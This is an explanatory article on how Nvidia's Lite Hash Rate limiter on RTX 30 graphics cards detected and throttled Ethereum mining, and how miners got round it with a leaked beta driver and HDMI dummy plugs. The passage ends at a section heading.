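# How Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limit on Ethereum mining was defeated

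## Ethereum mining, graphics cards and the shortage of 2021

Lite Hash Rate (LHR) is Nvidia's label for GeForce RTX 30 gaming cards that slow down when they detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The first card with the limit, the RTX 3060, went on sale in February 2021 without the label; miners and the press later called its limiter LHR v1. Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers and said that owners could not remove the limit. Within three weeks, a beta driver from Nvidia removed it. By August 2021, mining software had recovered about 70% of full speed on the limited cards then on sale, and in May 2022 two software teams recovered all of it.

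The episode publicly tested a vendor's restriction on a chip that the buyer physically possesses. Some proposals for controlling AI chips would use the same kind of restriction.

### Proof of work and Ethash

Ethereum is a ledger of transactions that many computers share, with no central operator, so its users need a way to agree on the order of transactions. Until September 2022 they used proof of work. A miner's computer gathered dozens or hundreds of pending transactions into a block, as the Ethereum project's page *Mining* describes, and then searched for a puzzle solution that was hard to find but easy to check. The miner who found a solution broadcast the block, and the other computers checked it and added it to their copies of the ledger. In return, the miner collected transaction fees and newly issued ether, Ethereum's currency, which could be created only by mining.

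Miners solve the puzzle by guessing. The mining program combines a summary of the block with an arbitrary number (the nonce) and puts them through a hash function, a calculation whose output looks random but is always the same for a given input. If the output starts with enough zeros, the miner has solved the block. If not, the program changes the nonce and tries again. Nobody knows a better method, so a miner's income is proportional to the number of guesses the hardware makes each second. This number is the hash rate, which miners measure in millions of hashes per second (MH/s) for graphics cards.

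Ethereum's hash function was Ethash. Its designers wanted to keep ASICs, chips that do only one calculation, out of mining. *Dagger-Hashimoto*, the Ethereum project's page on Ethash's predecessor, lists minimising the benefit of specialised hardware as a goal. The designers made each guess depend on reading a lot of memory. Ethereum miners bought gaming cards because they already have plenty of fast memory.

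The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash*, the official specification in code, gives the steps. The program hashes the block summary and the nonce into 64 bytes and copies the result to fill a 128-byte working buffer. It uses the buffer to compute a position in a very large table, which miners call the DAG (for "directed acyclic graph"), then reads 128 bytes there and mixes them into the buffer. It does this 64 times. Each position depends on the data from the previous read, so the program cannot work out the positions in advance. After the last read, it compresses the buffer, hashes it once more and checks for the zeros. One guess therefore requires reading a total of 8,192 bytes from places scattered across the table.

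The DAG began at 2^30 bytes, a little over 1 GB, and grew by about 2^23 bytes (8 MB) every 30,000 blocks, a period called an epoch. At epoch 394, the one Nvidia used when it published mining speeds in February 2021, the DAG was about 4.4 GB. A graphics chip keeps some recently used data in a fast on-chip cache, but the cache of an RTX 3080 holds only 5 MB, roughly a thousandth of the DAG, so nearly every read has to go to the card's memory chips.

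A computer can do without the DAG by computing each entry as needed from a much smaller table, about 68 MB at epoch 394. Computers that only check other people's blocks do this. But each 64-byte entry takes 256 reads from the small table, so a single guess would take 32,768 reads and move 256 times as much data as reading the entries from the DAG. The extra reading doesn't matter when checking one block, but for a miner making tens of millions of guesses a second, it far outweighs the memory saved.

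### Why memory speed sets the hash rate

If every guess reads 8,192 bytes, a card cannot make more guesses per second than its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can read each second) divided by 8,192.

For the RTX 3060, MSI's *GeForce RTX™ 3060 GAMING 12G*, a card maker's specification sheet, has memory running at 15 gigabits per second (Gbps) on each of 192 data lines. Multiply the two, divide by eight to turn bits into bytes, and the bandwidth is 360 GB/s. Then:

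360,000,000,000 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 43.9 million hashes per second

For the larger RTX 3080, Nvidia gives 760 GB/s in its whitepaper on the Ampere GA102 chip. The same division yields about 92.8 million.

Testers reached between 91% and 96% of these ceilings. Tom's Hardware's *How to Optimize Your GPU for Ethereum Mining (Updated)* (2021) puts the RTX 3060 at around 41 MH/s on factory settings. The mining pool 2Miners, in *Nvidia RTX 3060 Mines Ethereum without Restrictions* (2021), reported 42 MH/s in the first seconds of mining, before the limiter acted. On the RTX 3080, Tom's Hardware measured 85 MH/s, and Crypto Mining Blog's *Mining Ethereum with ASUS TUF Gaming GeForce RTX 3080 Video Card* (2021) reports 87 MH/s for another maker's model. Tom's Hardware found that RTX 30 cards run their memory about 0.5 Gbps below its rated speed when they mine, which explains some of the gap. Heat probably accounts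 for some of the rest on the RTX 3080, because the memory on the model that Tom's Hardware tested reached 108 to 110 °C.

Other published results exceed this ceiling. Tom's Hardware measured 48.6 MH/s on an RTX 3060, and Crypto Mining Blog measured 97.5 MH/s on an RTX 3080. Both testers had overclocked the memory, running it faster than its rated speed, which raises the bandwidth and therefore the ceiling. In the tuning program they used, an extra 1,000 MHz adds about 2 Gbps per data line. The bandwidths and ceilings below follow from the memory speeds, after subtracting the 0.5 Gbps that the cards lose while mining.

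| Card and memory setting | Memory speed | Bandwidth | Ceiling | Measured | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060, factory | 14.5 Gbps | 348 GB/s | 42.5 MH/s | 41 and 42 MH/s | Tom's Hardware, 2Miners |
| RTX 3060, +1,250 MHz | 17.0 Gbps | 408 GB/s | 49.8 MH/s | 48.6 MH/s | Tom's Hardware |
| RTX 3080, factory | 18.5 Gbps | 740 GB/s | 90.3 MH/s | 85 and 87 MH/s | Tom's Hardware, Crypto Mining Blog |
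| RTX 3080, +1,000 MHz | 20.5 Gbps | 820 GB/s | 100.1 MH/s | 97.5 MH/s | Crypto Mining Blog |

The calculation also works for an older generation. A Bitcoin Stack Exchange user calculated that a GTX 1070 mining at 30 MH/s must read 245.76 GB/s, close to the card's rated bandwidth of 256 GB/s.

The chip's computing power, by contrast, hardly affects the hash rate. The RTX 3070 has a faster chip than the RTX 3060 Ti but the same memory, and Tom's Hardware measured close to 52 MH/s on both at factory settings. When the testers raised the RTX 3070's processor speed from 960 MHz to 1.9 GHz, the hash rate stayed the same and the card used more electricity. Miners, who were paying mostly for a gaming card's memory, therefore ran the processor slower and the memory faster.

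### The parts of a card that can hold a restriction

A manufacturer can limit a graphics card's mining speed in four places: the chip, the card's firmware, the driver on the owner's computer and the mining software. The owner has much more control over some of these than others.

Neither the owner nor Nvidia can change the chip's circuits after it leaves the factory, so a restriction built into them is permanent.

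The firmware, or vBIOS, is a small program stored on the card that starts the chip and sets things like clock speeds and memory timings. Miners will modify it if the card accepts the changes. In earlier tests for *Which GPU Is Best for Mining Ethereum?*, Tom's Hardware loaded a modified BIOS onto a card from Nvidia's rival AMD so that its memory kept its tighter timings at higher speeds. Nvidia had blocked such changes on its own cards by signing the vBIOS, which means attaching a cryptographic mark that only the holder of Nvidia's secret key can produce. The mark no longer matches if anyone changes the program. Since the GeForce 900 series, a security processor inside the chip has prevented the card from starting with unauthorised firmware, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023). The tools that broke this lock appeared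 in August 2023, well after Ethereum mining had ended.

The driver is the Nvidia program that passes work from games and other software to the card. Nvidia keeps the source code closed, but the driver is stored on the owner's disk, and the owner decides which version to install and whether to update it. No one else offers a good substitute, so in practice owners choose among Nvidia's old and new drivers. Volunteers maintain an open-source Linux driver called Nouveau, but it supports cards newer than the GeForce 700 series poorly because Nvidia encrypts the cards' firmware, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* explains.

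Nvidia does not control the mining software. Independent programmers write it and can change it quickly, and card owners run whichever program pays best. A limiter therefore has to detect mining from what a program does on the card, which the programmers are free to change slightly.

### The shortage and the announcement of 18 February 2021

Nvidia launched the first RTX 30 cards in late 2020, and buyers struggled to find them from the start. TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* attributes the shortage to low production, bots that bought up stock for resale, and miners who bought in bulk. TechRadar did not estimate how much each contributed, which matters because a mining limit could only reduce demand from miners.

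An RTX 3090, the top model, could earn a miner about $15 a day in early 2021, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021), an article on the hardware site AnandTech. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, who liked being able to sell a whole shipment at once. Few cards reached the shops, and those that did cost far more than usual.

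On 18 February 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale at $329, Nvidia announced that the card's drivers would limit Ethereum mining. The drivers would detect "specific attributes" of the mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%, Nvidia's Matt Wuebbling wrote in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. Nvidia also confirmed that the limit would apply under Linux as well as Windows. Most dedicated miners were thought to use Linux, so a Windows-only limit would have had little effect.

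The second measure was a separate line of cards for miners, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor or CMP. These cards have no display outputs, so gamers cannot connect a monitor to them. According to Wuebbling, omitting the outputs improves airflow and lets miners pack the cards more tightly, and a lower peak voltage and frequency saves power. He also argued that CMP cards would not reduce the supply of GeForce cards to gamers, because their chips do not meet the GeForce specification. Smith and Cutress thought some CMP cards might use chips with defective video circuits, but they had no confirmation.

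Nvidia announced four models of mining card, from the 30HX at 26 MH/s to the 90HX at 86 MH/s. Smith and Cutress were unimpressed, calculating that the 90HX makes 0.27 MH/s per watt, compared with 0.44 for the RTX 3080. The comparison is probably unfair to the 90HX, though, because they used Nvidia's rated power for it, 320 watts, but figures for the RTX 3080 that look like those of a tuned card, at 224 watts. On factory settings, the RTX 3080 that Crypto Mining Blog tested made 87 MH/s at around 320 watts, almost the same as Nvidia's figures for the 90HX.

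A stronger objection was that CMP cards would be hard to resell. A miner who quits can recover part of the cost of a GeForce card by selling it to a gamer, but only another miner has a use for a CMP card. This suited Nvidia, because used mining cards had flooded the market after the previous boom and hurt its sales. Smith and Cutress still expected miners to buy CMP cards, because miners were then buying almost anything.

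Neither measure affected the RTX 30 cards that people already owned. Nvidia told PC Gamer that the limit applied only to the new card (*Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*). It had little choice, because owners of the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070, 3080 and 3090 already had drivers that ran the cards at full mining speed. Smith and Cutress pointed out that if Nvidia put a limit into every future driver, miners would keep the old one.

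Nvidia could impose the limit on a new model, the desktop RTX 3060, because no unrestricted driver for it was publicly available. However, Nvidia had been shipping a laptop version of the RTX 3060, with drivers, since late January, and Smith and Cutress noted that this gave anyone who wanted to modify the desktop driver something to work from. They expected problems with the driver anyway, because miners would need to break only one version for every RTX 3060 to mine at full speed. Nvidia replied that the limit did not depend on the driver alone.

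## How the limiter detected mining and cut the hash rate

The limiter has two parts. A detector checks whether the program running on the card is mining Ethereum. If it is, a throttle cuts the card's speed roughly in half. Miners called this slowed state an LHR lock. The card stays locked until the mining stops for a short while.

Nvidia never documented how the limiter detected mining or how it cut the hash rate. Public knowledge comes from a few sentences by the company, measurements by miners and journalists, and outsiders' inferences. The measurements are fairly reliable, and the inferences fit them, but nobody outside Nvidia confirmed the inferences.

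### What Nvidia disclosed

Wuebbling's February 2021 announcement mentioned "specific attributes" of the Ethereum algorithm without naming any. According to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, the limiter acts only on Dagger Hashimoto or algorithms like Ethash, and an Nvidia spokesperson explained that ether had the highest yield of any coin mineable on graphics cards. Nvidia told PC Gamer that the same driver would not slow older RTX 30 cards, so the limit depends on the card model as well as the program.

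In its second announcement, on 18 May 2021, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling described the affected models and their new label but not how the limiter worked. HEXUS noticed that the post did not mention any change to the limiter since February, although miners had easily got around the first version.

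Nvidia had an obvious reason to keep quiet, since a published detection rule would have told miners exactly what to avoid.

### The slowdown on an RTX 3080 Ti

In autumn 2021, the mining pool 2Miners tested two RTX 3080 Ti cards in a Windows 10 computer. The testers capped the power at 70%, raised the memory clock by 1,000 MHz and ran the mining program PhoenixMiner without a workaround for the limiter. The program reported about 116 MH/s right after launch. Two minutes later, the hash rate had settled at about 64 MH/s, a cut of 45%.

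At 8,192 bytes per guess, the card went from reading about 950 GB/s to about 524 GB/s.

When Nvidia announced the limit, Smith and Cutress did not know whether the driver would lower the card's frequency or confine mining to half of the hardware. The 2Miners data are evidence against a lower memory frequency. The monitoring software showed that a locked card's memory controller, the circuit that handles reads and writes, was busy only 66% of the time. If the limiter had slowed the memory, a mining program would have kept it busy almost constantly. A lower processor frequency is also unlikely unless the drop was very large, because processor speed hardly affects the hash rate. More probably, the throttle makes the chip send fewer read requests to memory still running at normal speed.

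The throttle also seems to cut the hash rate by a fixed share rather than cap it at a fixed number. 2Miners measured 63 to 64 MH/s on locked cards with the memory clock raised by 1,000 MHz, and 65 to 66 MH/s with it raised by 1,300 MHz. Notebookcheck reported around 57 MH/s for the same model at factory settings. If the memory speeds follow the same rule as on the other RTX 30 cards, they were about 20.5, 21.1 and 18.5 Gbps respectively, which works out to about 3.1 MH/s per Gbps in each case. The memory controller's load was 66% at both 2Miners settings.

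GMiner, another mining program designed to mine above the locked rate, gave a similar result. In a companion article on it, 2Miners (2021) saw a card run at about 78 MH/s for three hours and then drop to about 43, again a cut of 45% but from a lower starting speed. A lock could therefore leave a card well below the usual 64 MH/s if the program was already running it below full speed when the limiter acted.

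On the RTX 3060, the cut was closer to the 50% Nvidia had announced. According to Shilov's *Tests Preview Limits of Nvidia's Crypto-Limited RTX 3060 LHR, RTX 3080 Ti*, the Chinese website Expreview measured 20 to 22 MH/s on a revised RTX 3060 made by Zotac, half the rate of an RTX 3060 without a limit.

### When the limiter trips and how it resets

The time before a lock varied from seconds to more than a day. Expreview's revised RTX 3060 mined at about 21 MH/s from the start, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, 3060 LHR Tested in Cryptomining Workloads* (2021), whereas the first version began at 40 MH/s and then slowed. The RTX 3080 Ti took up to two minutes to lock with PhoenixMiner. But when 2Miners ran another program, lolMiner, on the same cards, the log recorded a lock at about the time the cards finished building the DAG, which took one of them 3.4 seconds.

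The real hash rate may have dropped in less than the two minutes PhoenixMiner showed. The program displays its own estimates, and if it averages over recent seconds, the displayed rate falls later than the real one.

The longest delays before a lock suggest that the limiter kept measuring a card's activity and tripped when the measurement crossed a threshold. With one version of GMiner, 2Miners found that the cards ran steadily for 24 to 36 hours before one of them locked, and it was not always the same card. The program and its settings had not changed in that time. A detector that recognised mining software by its file name or a stretch of its code would have acted at launch or not at all. GMiner was probably running just below the threshold, where a small fluctuation was enough to cross it.

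At 64 reads per guess, a card mining at 116 MH/s makes more than seven billion reads from the DAG every second, so the detector would not need two minutes to collect data. If Nvidia built in a delay, it may have done so to ignore legitimate programs that briefly behave like a miner. The revised RTX 3060 locked immediately, which suggests that Nvidia later shortened or removed the delay, though Expreview tested only one such card.

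A locked card recovers without a restart when the program briefly stops mining. GMiner took 30 seconds to detect and clear a lock, during which the hash rate was zero. T-Rex's *LHR guide*, the instructions for another mining program, gives a pause of 20 seconds. 2Miners' tests show no lasting penalty for repeated locks. In one 26-hour run, GMiner went through eight locks and, at 30 seconds each, lost four minutes of mining.

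Because the limiter reset this quickly, programmers trying to defeat it lost less than a minute on each failed attempt. Each failure showed that they had gone too far, so they could find the threshold by trial and error and tune their programs to stay below it.

### What the detector probably measures

Outsiders suggested that the driver could detect mining from a program's calculations or from the way it reads memory. Smith and Cutress assumed that it would detect the mathematics passing through the card. In *Nvidia announces official “anti-cryptomining” software drivers*, the security writer Ducklin relayed reports that the driver looks for memory use resembling that of Dagger-Hashimoto, whose unusual access patterns a miner cannot avoid.

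Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, explained that memory use would make a good signal because Ethereum's constant random reads differ from the memory use of games and even of most other computing work. Smith was describing the workload and did not know what Nvidia's detector measured.

The coins that the limiter slowed give some indirect evidence of how it detected mining. Most of the reports below are about the RTX 3080 Ti in mid-2021, but the Cortex report is about a pre-release RTX 3060.

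| Coin | Mining algorithm | Slowed? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | Ethash | Yes | 2Miners, Guru3D, Notebookcheck |
| Ethereum Classic | Etchash | Yes | 2Miners, Guru3D, Notebookcheck |
| Ergo | Autolykos | Yes | Guru3D, Notebookcheck |
| Ravencoin | KawPow | Reports conflict | Guru3D (no), Notebookcheck (yes) |
| Conflux | Octopus | No | Guru3D, Notebookcheck |
| Cortex | Cuckoo Cycle variant | No | Tom's Hardware |

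Guru3D's *RTX 3080 Ti mining limiter also affects other cryptocurrencies* relied on social media posts, including one by someone who had tested a card under both Windows and HiveOS, a mining operating system. Conflux ran at the expected 97 MH/s and Ravencoin at about 52. Notebookcheck listed Ravencoin among the slowed coins, but Guru3D is more convincing because it reports a measured rate that matches what an unrestricted card should reach.

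The limit on Ethereum Classic is expected because its algorithm, Etchash, is closely related to Ethash. The limit on Ergo favours the memory explanation, because Ergo's algorithm uses a different hash function from Ethereum's but also reads a large table at scattered positions. Scattered reads cannot be the whole signal, though. The algorithms for Conflux and Ravencoin also read large tables, but they do much more arithmetic between reads, and Conflux ran at full speed. The detector may combine several measurements, such as how random the reads are and how little calculation accompanies them. The test results also do not rule out that Nvidia wrote a separate rule for each algorithm.

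### Telling a miner from other programs

To limit mining, Nvidia had to work out what a piece of software was for. Billy Tallis, commenting on Smith and Cutress's article, thought that deciding when to apply a lock was harder than building a secure one. He was replying to a reader who had cited Intel's processors that owners cannot overclock as proof that such locks can last. Tallis said that a chip can easily measure its own clock speed, and that the maker knows which models may exceed the limit. He compared Nvidia's limiter to an antivirus engine inside the driver and expected it to go badly.

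Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* lists machine learning, cryptography and work in Adobe's graphics programs as tasks that might resemble mining. If Nvidia set the detector to react to anything like mining, it would slow some of this work. If the detector reacted only to a close match with Ethash, miners could avoid it by switching to another coin or altering their programs.

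A third commenter on the AnandTech article, posting as Butterfish, thought Tallis was too pessimistic. A virus writer can change the virus at will, but miners cannot change Ethash without a hard fork, in which the network moves to new rules and may split into an old coin and a new one. Nvidia therefore needed to recognise only one stable memory pattern.

This is a good argument, but it covers only part of what a miner can change. Every valid guess needs 64 dependent reads from the DAG, but programmers control how quickly the program makes its guesses, when it pauses, and what other work it runs on the card at the same time. A detector that measures activity over time is sensitive to all three.

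Nvidia chose a narrow detector, and testers found no harm to ordinary users. In Expreview's tests, the revised RTX 3060 ran games as fast as the earlier version. Smith had seen only Ethereum mining trigger the limiter in AnandTech's use of the RTX 3060.

In October 2021, Puget Systems, an American workstation builder, ran the most careful check of whether the limiter slowed work other than mining. It compared two RTX 3070 cards from the same maker, one with the limiter and one without, using the same driver and six professional programs for video editing, rendering and photogrammetry (reconstructing 3D shapes from photographs). The card with the limiter lost no performance in any of them and was slightly faster, which Puget Systems said might be due to variation between individual cards.

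These results rule out a detector that often mistakes creative work for mining. However, Puget Systems had only one card of each kind and did not test machine learning or cryptography, where mistakes seemed more likely. A program that spends most of its time reading random entries from a large table would have been a harder test.

Because the detector was narrow, miners could switch to other coins. Tom's Hardware reported that the YouTuber CryptoLeo tried several on an RTX 3060 before the card's release. The card ran Octopus and Cortex at full speed and earned about $6.50 a day. These coins were generally less profitable than Ethereum, but Tom's Hardware still considered the income enough to attract miners.

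Nvidia also chose to slow mining rather than stop it, so a program mistaken for mining would run at a lower speed instead of failing. But a miner with low costs could still make money on a locked card. Ducklin gave the extreme case of criminals who install mining software on other people's computers. They do not pay for the cards or the electricity, so they still profit at half the hash rate.

### Versions of the limiter and cards without one

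Nvidia eventually used the limiter on most RTX 30 desktop cards. Only miners and the press numbered its versions. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) sorts the cards by version, and the dates and labels below also draw on Nvidia's announcements, Smith and 2Miners.

| Version | Cards | Date | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHR v1 | RTX 3060, first version | On sale 25 February 2021 | No LHR label |
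| LHR v2 | RTX 3060, revised | Shipping from mid-May 2021 | Varied by maker |
| LHR v2 | RTX 3060 Ti, RTX 3070, RTX 3080 10GB, newly made | Shipping from late May 2021 | "LHR" on the box and in shop listings |
| LHR v2 | RTX 3070 Ti, RTX 3080 Ti | Announced 31 May 2021 | No LHR label at launch |
| LHR v3 | RTX 3050 8GB, RTX 3080 12GB | 2022 | "LHR", with no version number |

Nvidia labelled the limited versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti because those cards had first gone on sale without a limit, and it needed to tell buyers that the new ones were different. Smith thought the label was probably also legally required. The RTX 3080 Ti and 3070 Ti had no unrestricted version to be distinguished from, and Nvidia made no official statement about their hash rate, so buyers learned of the limit from rumours and then from tests. Buyers also could not tell from a label that the limiter had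 changed in LHR v3. The change mattered to miners because, in May 2022, NiceHash's software recovered only 90% of full speed on LHR v3 cards.

Nvidia exempted the RTX 3090, the fastest card in the range when the limit began. Smith attributes this to weaker demand from miners, because the $1,500 card took longer to earn back its price than an RTX 3080 or 3060 Ti. Laptop cards in the RTX 30 series also had no limit as of January 2022, according to *LHR is not a doom!* (2022), a buying guide from the mining software company Kryptex.

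The RTX 3060 caused the most confusion, because both versions had a limiter and many boxes looked alike. Gigabyte listed its revised cards as "Revision 2.0", according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief For Crypto-Fatigued*. Other makers used other codes. igor'sLAB warned that customers would not easily know which version they had until they installed it. Reading the chip's device number with a diagnostic program was a reliable way to find out. According to *NVIDIA RTX 30 Lite Hash Rate series*, the first RTX 3060 has a GA106-300 chip with device number 2503, and the revised card has a GA106-302 chip with device number 2504.

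## The check between driver, firmware and chip, and the beta driver that removed it

In February 2021, people who hoped to remove the limit expected to do it by altering the driver or the vBIOS. Nvidia said this would not work, first telling PC Gamer that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter". In a more careful statement, quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, it said that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver because of "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS". Bryan Del Rizzo, Nvidia's head of public relations for GeForce, told AnandTech's Ryan Smith the same on Twitter, adding that the limit was "not just a driver thing". Nvidia also said that going back to an older driver would not restore full speed, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA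 GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*.

The claim looked strong at first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia: RTX 3060 vBIOS Prevents Removal of Hash Rate Limiter* (2021) pointed out that owners could not alter the card's vBIOS, only replace it with a complete one from another card. A miner would therefore need an unrestricted vBIOS, either written from scratch or leaked by someone in the supply chain, and a matching rewritten driver. The article predicted that somebody would eventually manage this, but too late to matter. Miners ultimately got past the limiter without an unrestricted vBIOS or a rewritten driver.

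### What a signature check can guarantee

Nvidia never published how the handshake worked. Smith's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021) describes it as signature checks on the vBIOS and the driver. If the driver check worked like the vBIOS check, the card would reject any driver that a miner had altered to remove the limiter.

A valid signature proves that Nvidia made the driver and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the driver contains a limiter. Nvidia could be sure of that only if it never signed a driver without one. A signature also stays valid after Nvidia withdraws the driver, unless the driver has an expiry date or the device can reject old versions.

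None of this mattered when the RTX 3060 went on sale, because no unrestricted driver for it was available yet. Nvidia's statement about rollbacks was therefore true in February, but it would become false once a signed driver without the limit became public.

### False reports, then a real one

The first widely shared evidence of a bypass was wrong. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021) recounts that an anonymous Twitter account posted a screenshot of a mining dashboard on 10 March with the caption "Dammit Chinese mod". The screenshot came from a Vietnamese mining group and showed eight RTX 3060 cards running at a combined 362.75 MH/s, according to Stealth Optional. That is about 45 MH/s per card, roughly what an unrestricted RTX 3060 reaches when mining Ethereum, which helps explain why people believed it.

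The cards were mining Conflux, a coin that the limiter did not slow. DV Hardware's *NVIDIA anti-mining technique not hacked yet* (2021) reports that the hardware site Wccftech corrected its story on 11 March after noticing that the algorithm was Octopus. The person who had posted the screenshot confirmed that the coin was Conflux. Octopus is Conflux's algorithm, although some later accounts name Ravencoin as the coin.

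A few days later, a Guru3D forum user called hapghost reported 46 MH/s on Ethash with Nvidia's driver 470.05. In the post, which Wccftech reproduced, hapghost added that the card was still at 46 MH/s after six hours. This was much better evidence than the screenshot, because the post named the algorithm and the limiter normally took only a minute or two to act on this card. Notebookcheck's *The Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060's Etherium mining limit has been bypassed* still advised some scepticism, since hapghost was anonymous.

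On 15 March, 18 days after the card went on sale, the Japanese site PC Watch reported that it had confirmed a bypass with people involved, but it did not publish the method. English-language sites disagreed about what PC Watch had found. According to XDA Developers' translation, the method needed no change to the driver or BIOS, but bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reported that both needed modifying.

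Two German sites, ComputerBase and HardwareLuxx, tested cards the same day and found that the driver alone was enough to bypass the limit. HardwareLuxx got just over 35 MH/s with a special vBIOS and driver 470.05, then more than 41 MH/s with the same driver after restoring the original vBIOS, according to the translated passages in Mui's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Cryptomining Limiter Can Be Bypassed*.

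The "special" vBIOS was probably an ordinary one. HardwareLuxx took it from TechPowerUp's public collection, where hapghost had uploaded a copy of an ordinary card's vBIOS for others to compare. Readers may have assumed it was part of the bypass.

### Hash rates before and after

| Tester | Card | Usual driver | 470.05 | 470.05, memory overclocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardwareLuxx | EVGA XC Gaming | 21.7 MH/s | 41 MH/s | Not reported |
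| Legit Reviews | MSI Gaming X Trio | Just under 22 MH/s | Just under 42 MH/s | 50.2 MH/s |
| 2Miners | MSI Gaming X | 24–26 MH/s | Not reported | 48 MH/s |

Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* has the cleanest comparison. The testers mined with T-Rex on driver 461.72, then installed 470.05 on the same computer and mined again. They changed only the driver, and the hash rate almost doubled.

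This was a full unlock, meaning the card mined at the speed of an unrestricted card even when it mined only Ethereum. In Legit Reviews' test at factory settings, the card came within a few percent of about 42.5 MH/s, the most its memory allows. With the memory clock raised by 1,450 MHz, that limit rises to about 51 MH/s, and the card reached 50.2 MH/s.

2Miners ran its card for about 40 minutes without a drop in hash rate. It also tested Ravencoin and Zcoin, which ran 1–2% slower on the 470.05 beta driver than on 461.72, so the beta driver was not faster at mining in general.

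### Nvidia's admission

Nvidia confirmed the mistake on 16 March, saying that a developer driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter "in some configurations". HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* prints the full statement. Del Rizzo gave TechRadar the same statement for *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*.

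Nvidia had released 470.05 the week before to developers and to members of Windows Insider, Microsoft's programme for testing unfinished versions of Windows. Smith explains that its main attraction was being the first driver to let programs in Windows' built-in Linux environment use CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on graphics cards. Nvidia took the driver down, but HotHardware found working copies with a simple web search, and 2Miners linked to one in its article.

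Some readers suspected that Nvidia had removed the check on purpose, to sell more cards to miners without admitting it. bit-tech also wondered whether Nvidia had meant to unlock mining for people with a single card while still limiting large operations. An accident seems more likely. Nvidia was about to launch its CMP mining cards, and XDA Developers pointed out that an unlocked RTX 3060 put that launch at risk. Nvidia then reissued the card so that the driver would not work on it.

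### One card, a wide slot and a display

The 470.05 driver removed the limit only "in some configurations," and cards connected the way miners usually connect them stayed slow. Miners usually hang many cards on an open frame and connect each one through an x1 riser, a thin cable that carries one of the 16 data lanes in a full graphics slot. One lane is enough because the card keeps the DAG in its own memory and exchanges little data with the computer. Miners also rarely connect a monitor to each card.

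Later tests showed that several of the conditions in early accounts were unnecessary. Crypto Mining Blog, which measured 47 MH/s, had thought that the driver worked only with a single card, in an x16 slot, without an extension cable and with a monitor attached, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter has been cracked*.

The ban on extension cables was the first restriction found not to apply, because 2Miners ran its card on an x16 riser. The number of lanes did matter. 2Miners wrote that the card needed all 16, but Tom's Hardware's *Crypto Miners Fool Nvidia's Anti-Mining Limiter With $6 HDMI Dummy Plug* gives the minimum as eight lanes of PCIe 3.0, the standard for graphics card slots. 2Miners tested only an x16 connection, so its result does not contradict the lower figure.

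The monitor was off throughout 2Miners' test, which shows that the screen did not have to be on. 2Miners also concluded that a monitor was unnecessary, but the test doesn't establish that, because a card can often still detect a monitor that is switched off.

HardwareLuxx's tests with two cards show that the driver was checking for a connected display. Andreas Schilling, the site's editor, put an RTX 3060 in a computer whose main display card was an older RTX 2080 Ti. The RTX 3060 soon fell to 21–22 MH/s despite having the beta driver, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Cryptocurrency Mining Limit Bypassed Using Dummy HDMI*. HotHardware's *Simple GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Crypto Limiter Bypass Discovered* reports that the card returned to about 50 MH/s after Schilling put a dummy plug into its HDMI socket.

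A dummy plug is a small connector that gives the card the same identification data as a monitor would. People already used these plugs to run computers without a screen. Tom's Hardware found one on Amazon for $5.99.

A member of the Korean forum Quasar Zone had already used the plugs to run four RTX 3060 cards at about 48 MH/s each. Tyson (2021) reports in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060 ETH limiter bypassed by dumb dongle* that the computer had a dual-core Pentium processor from 2013 and a 700-watt power supply. Its owner connected the real monitor to the processor's built-in graphics, yet all four cards mined at full speed. The driver must therefore have been checking whether each card had something that looked like a display attached. It did not limit the number of cards or require a card to be the computer's main one.

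The beta driver lifted the limit, and the dummy plug only met one of the driver's conditions. The plug did nothing for a card with an ordinary driver. The headline on Tyson's article overstates the plug's role, as one reader complained.

After that, the main obstacle was the number of wide slots. Tom's Hardware reported that another Quasar Zone user connected seven cards with x16 riser cables and reached 337 MH/s, again about 48 per card, while drawing around 1,020 watts from the wall. Cheap motherboards made for mining were useless because most of their slots had only one lane. Miners had to find workstation boards with seven full-length slots, and some of these boards were nearly ten years old.

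The more serious restriction was that 470.05 ran only on Windows, so it helped people with a few cards more than it helped large mining farms, which mostly used Linux.

### Was there ever a real check?

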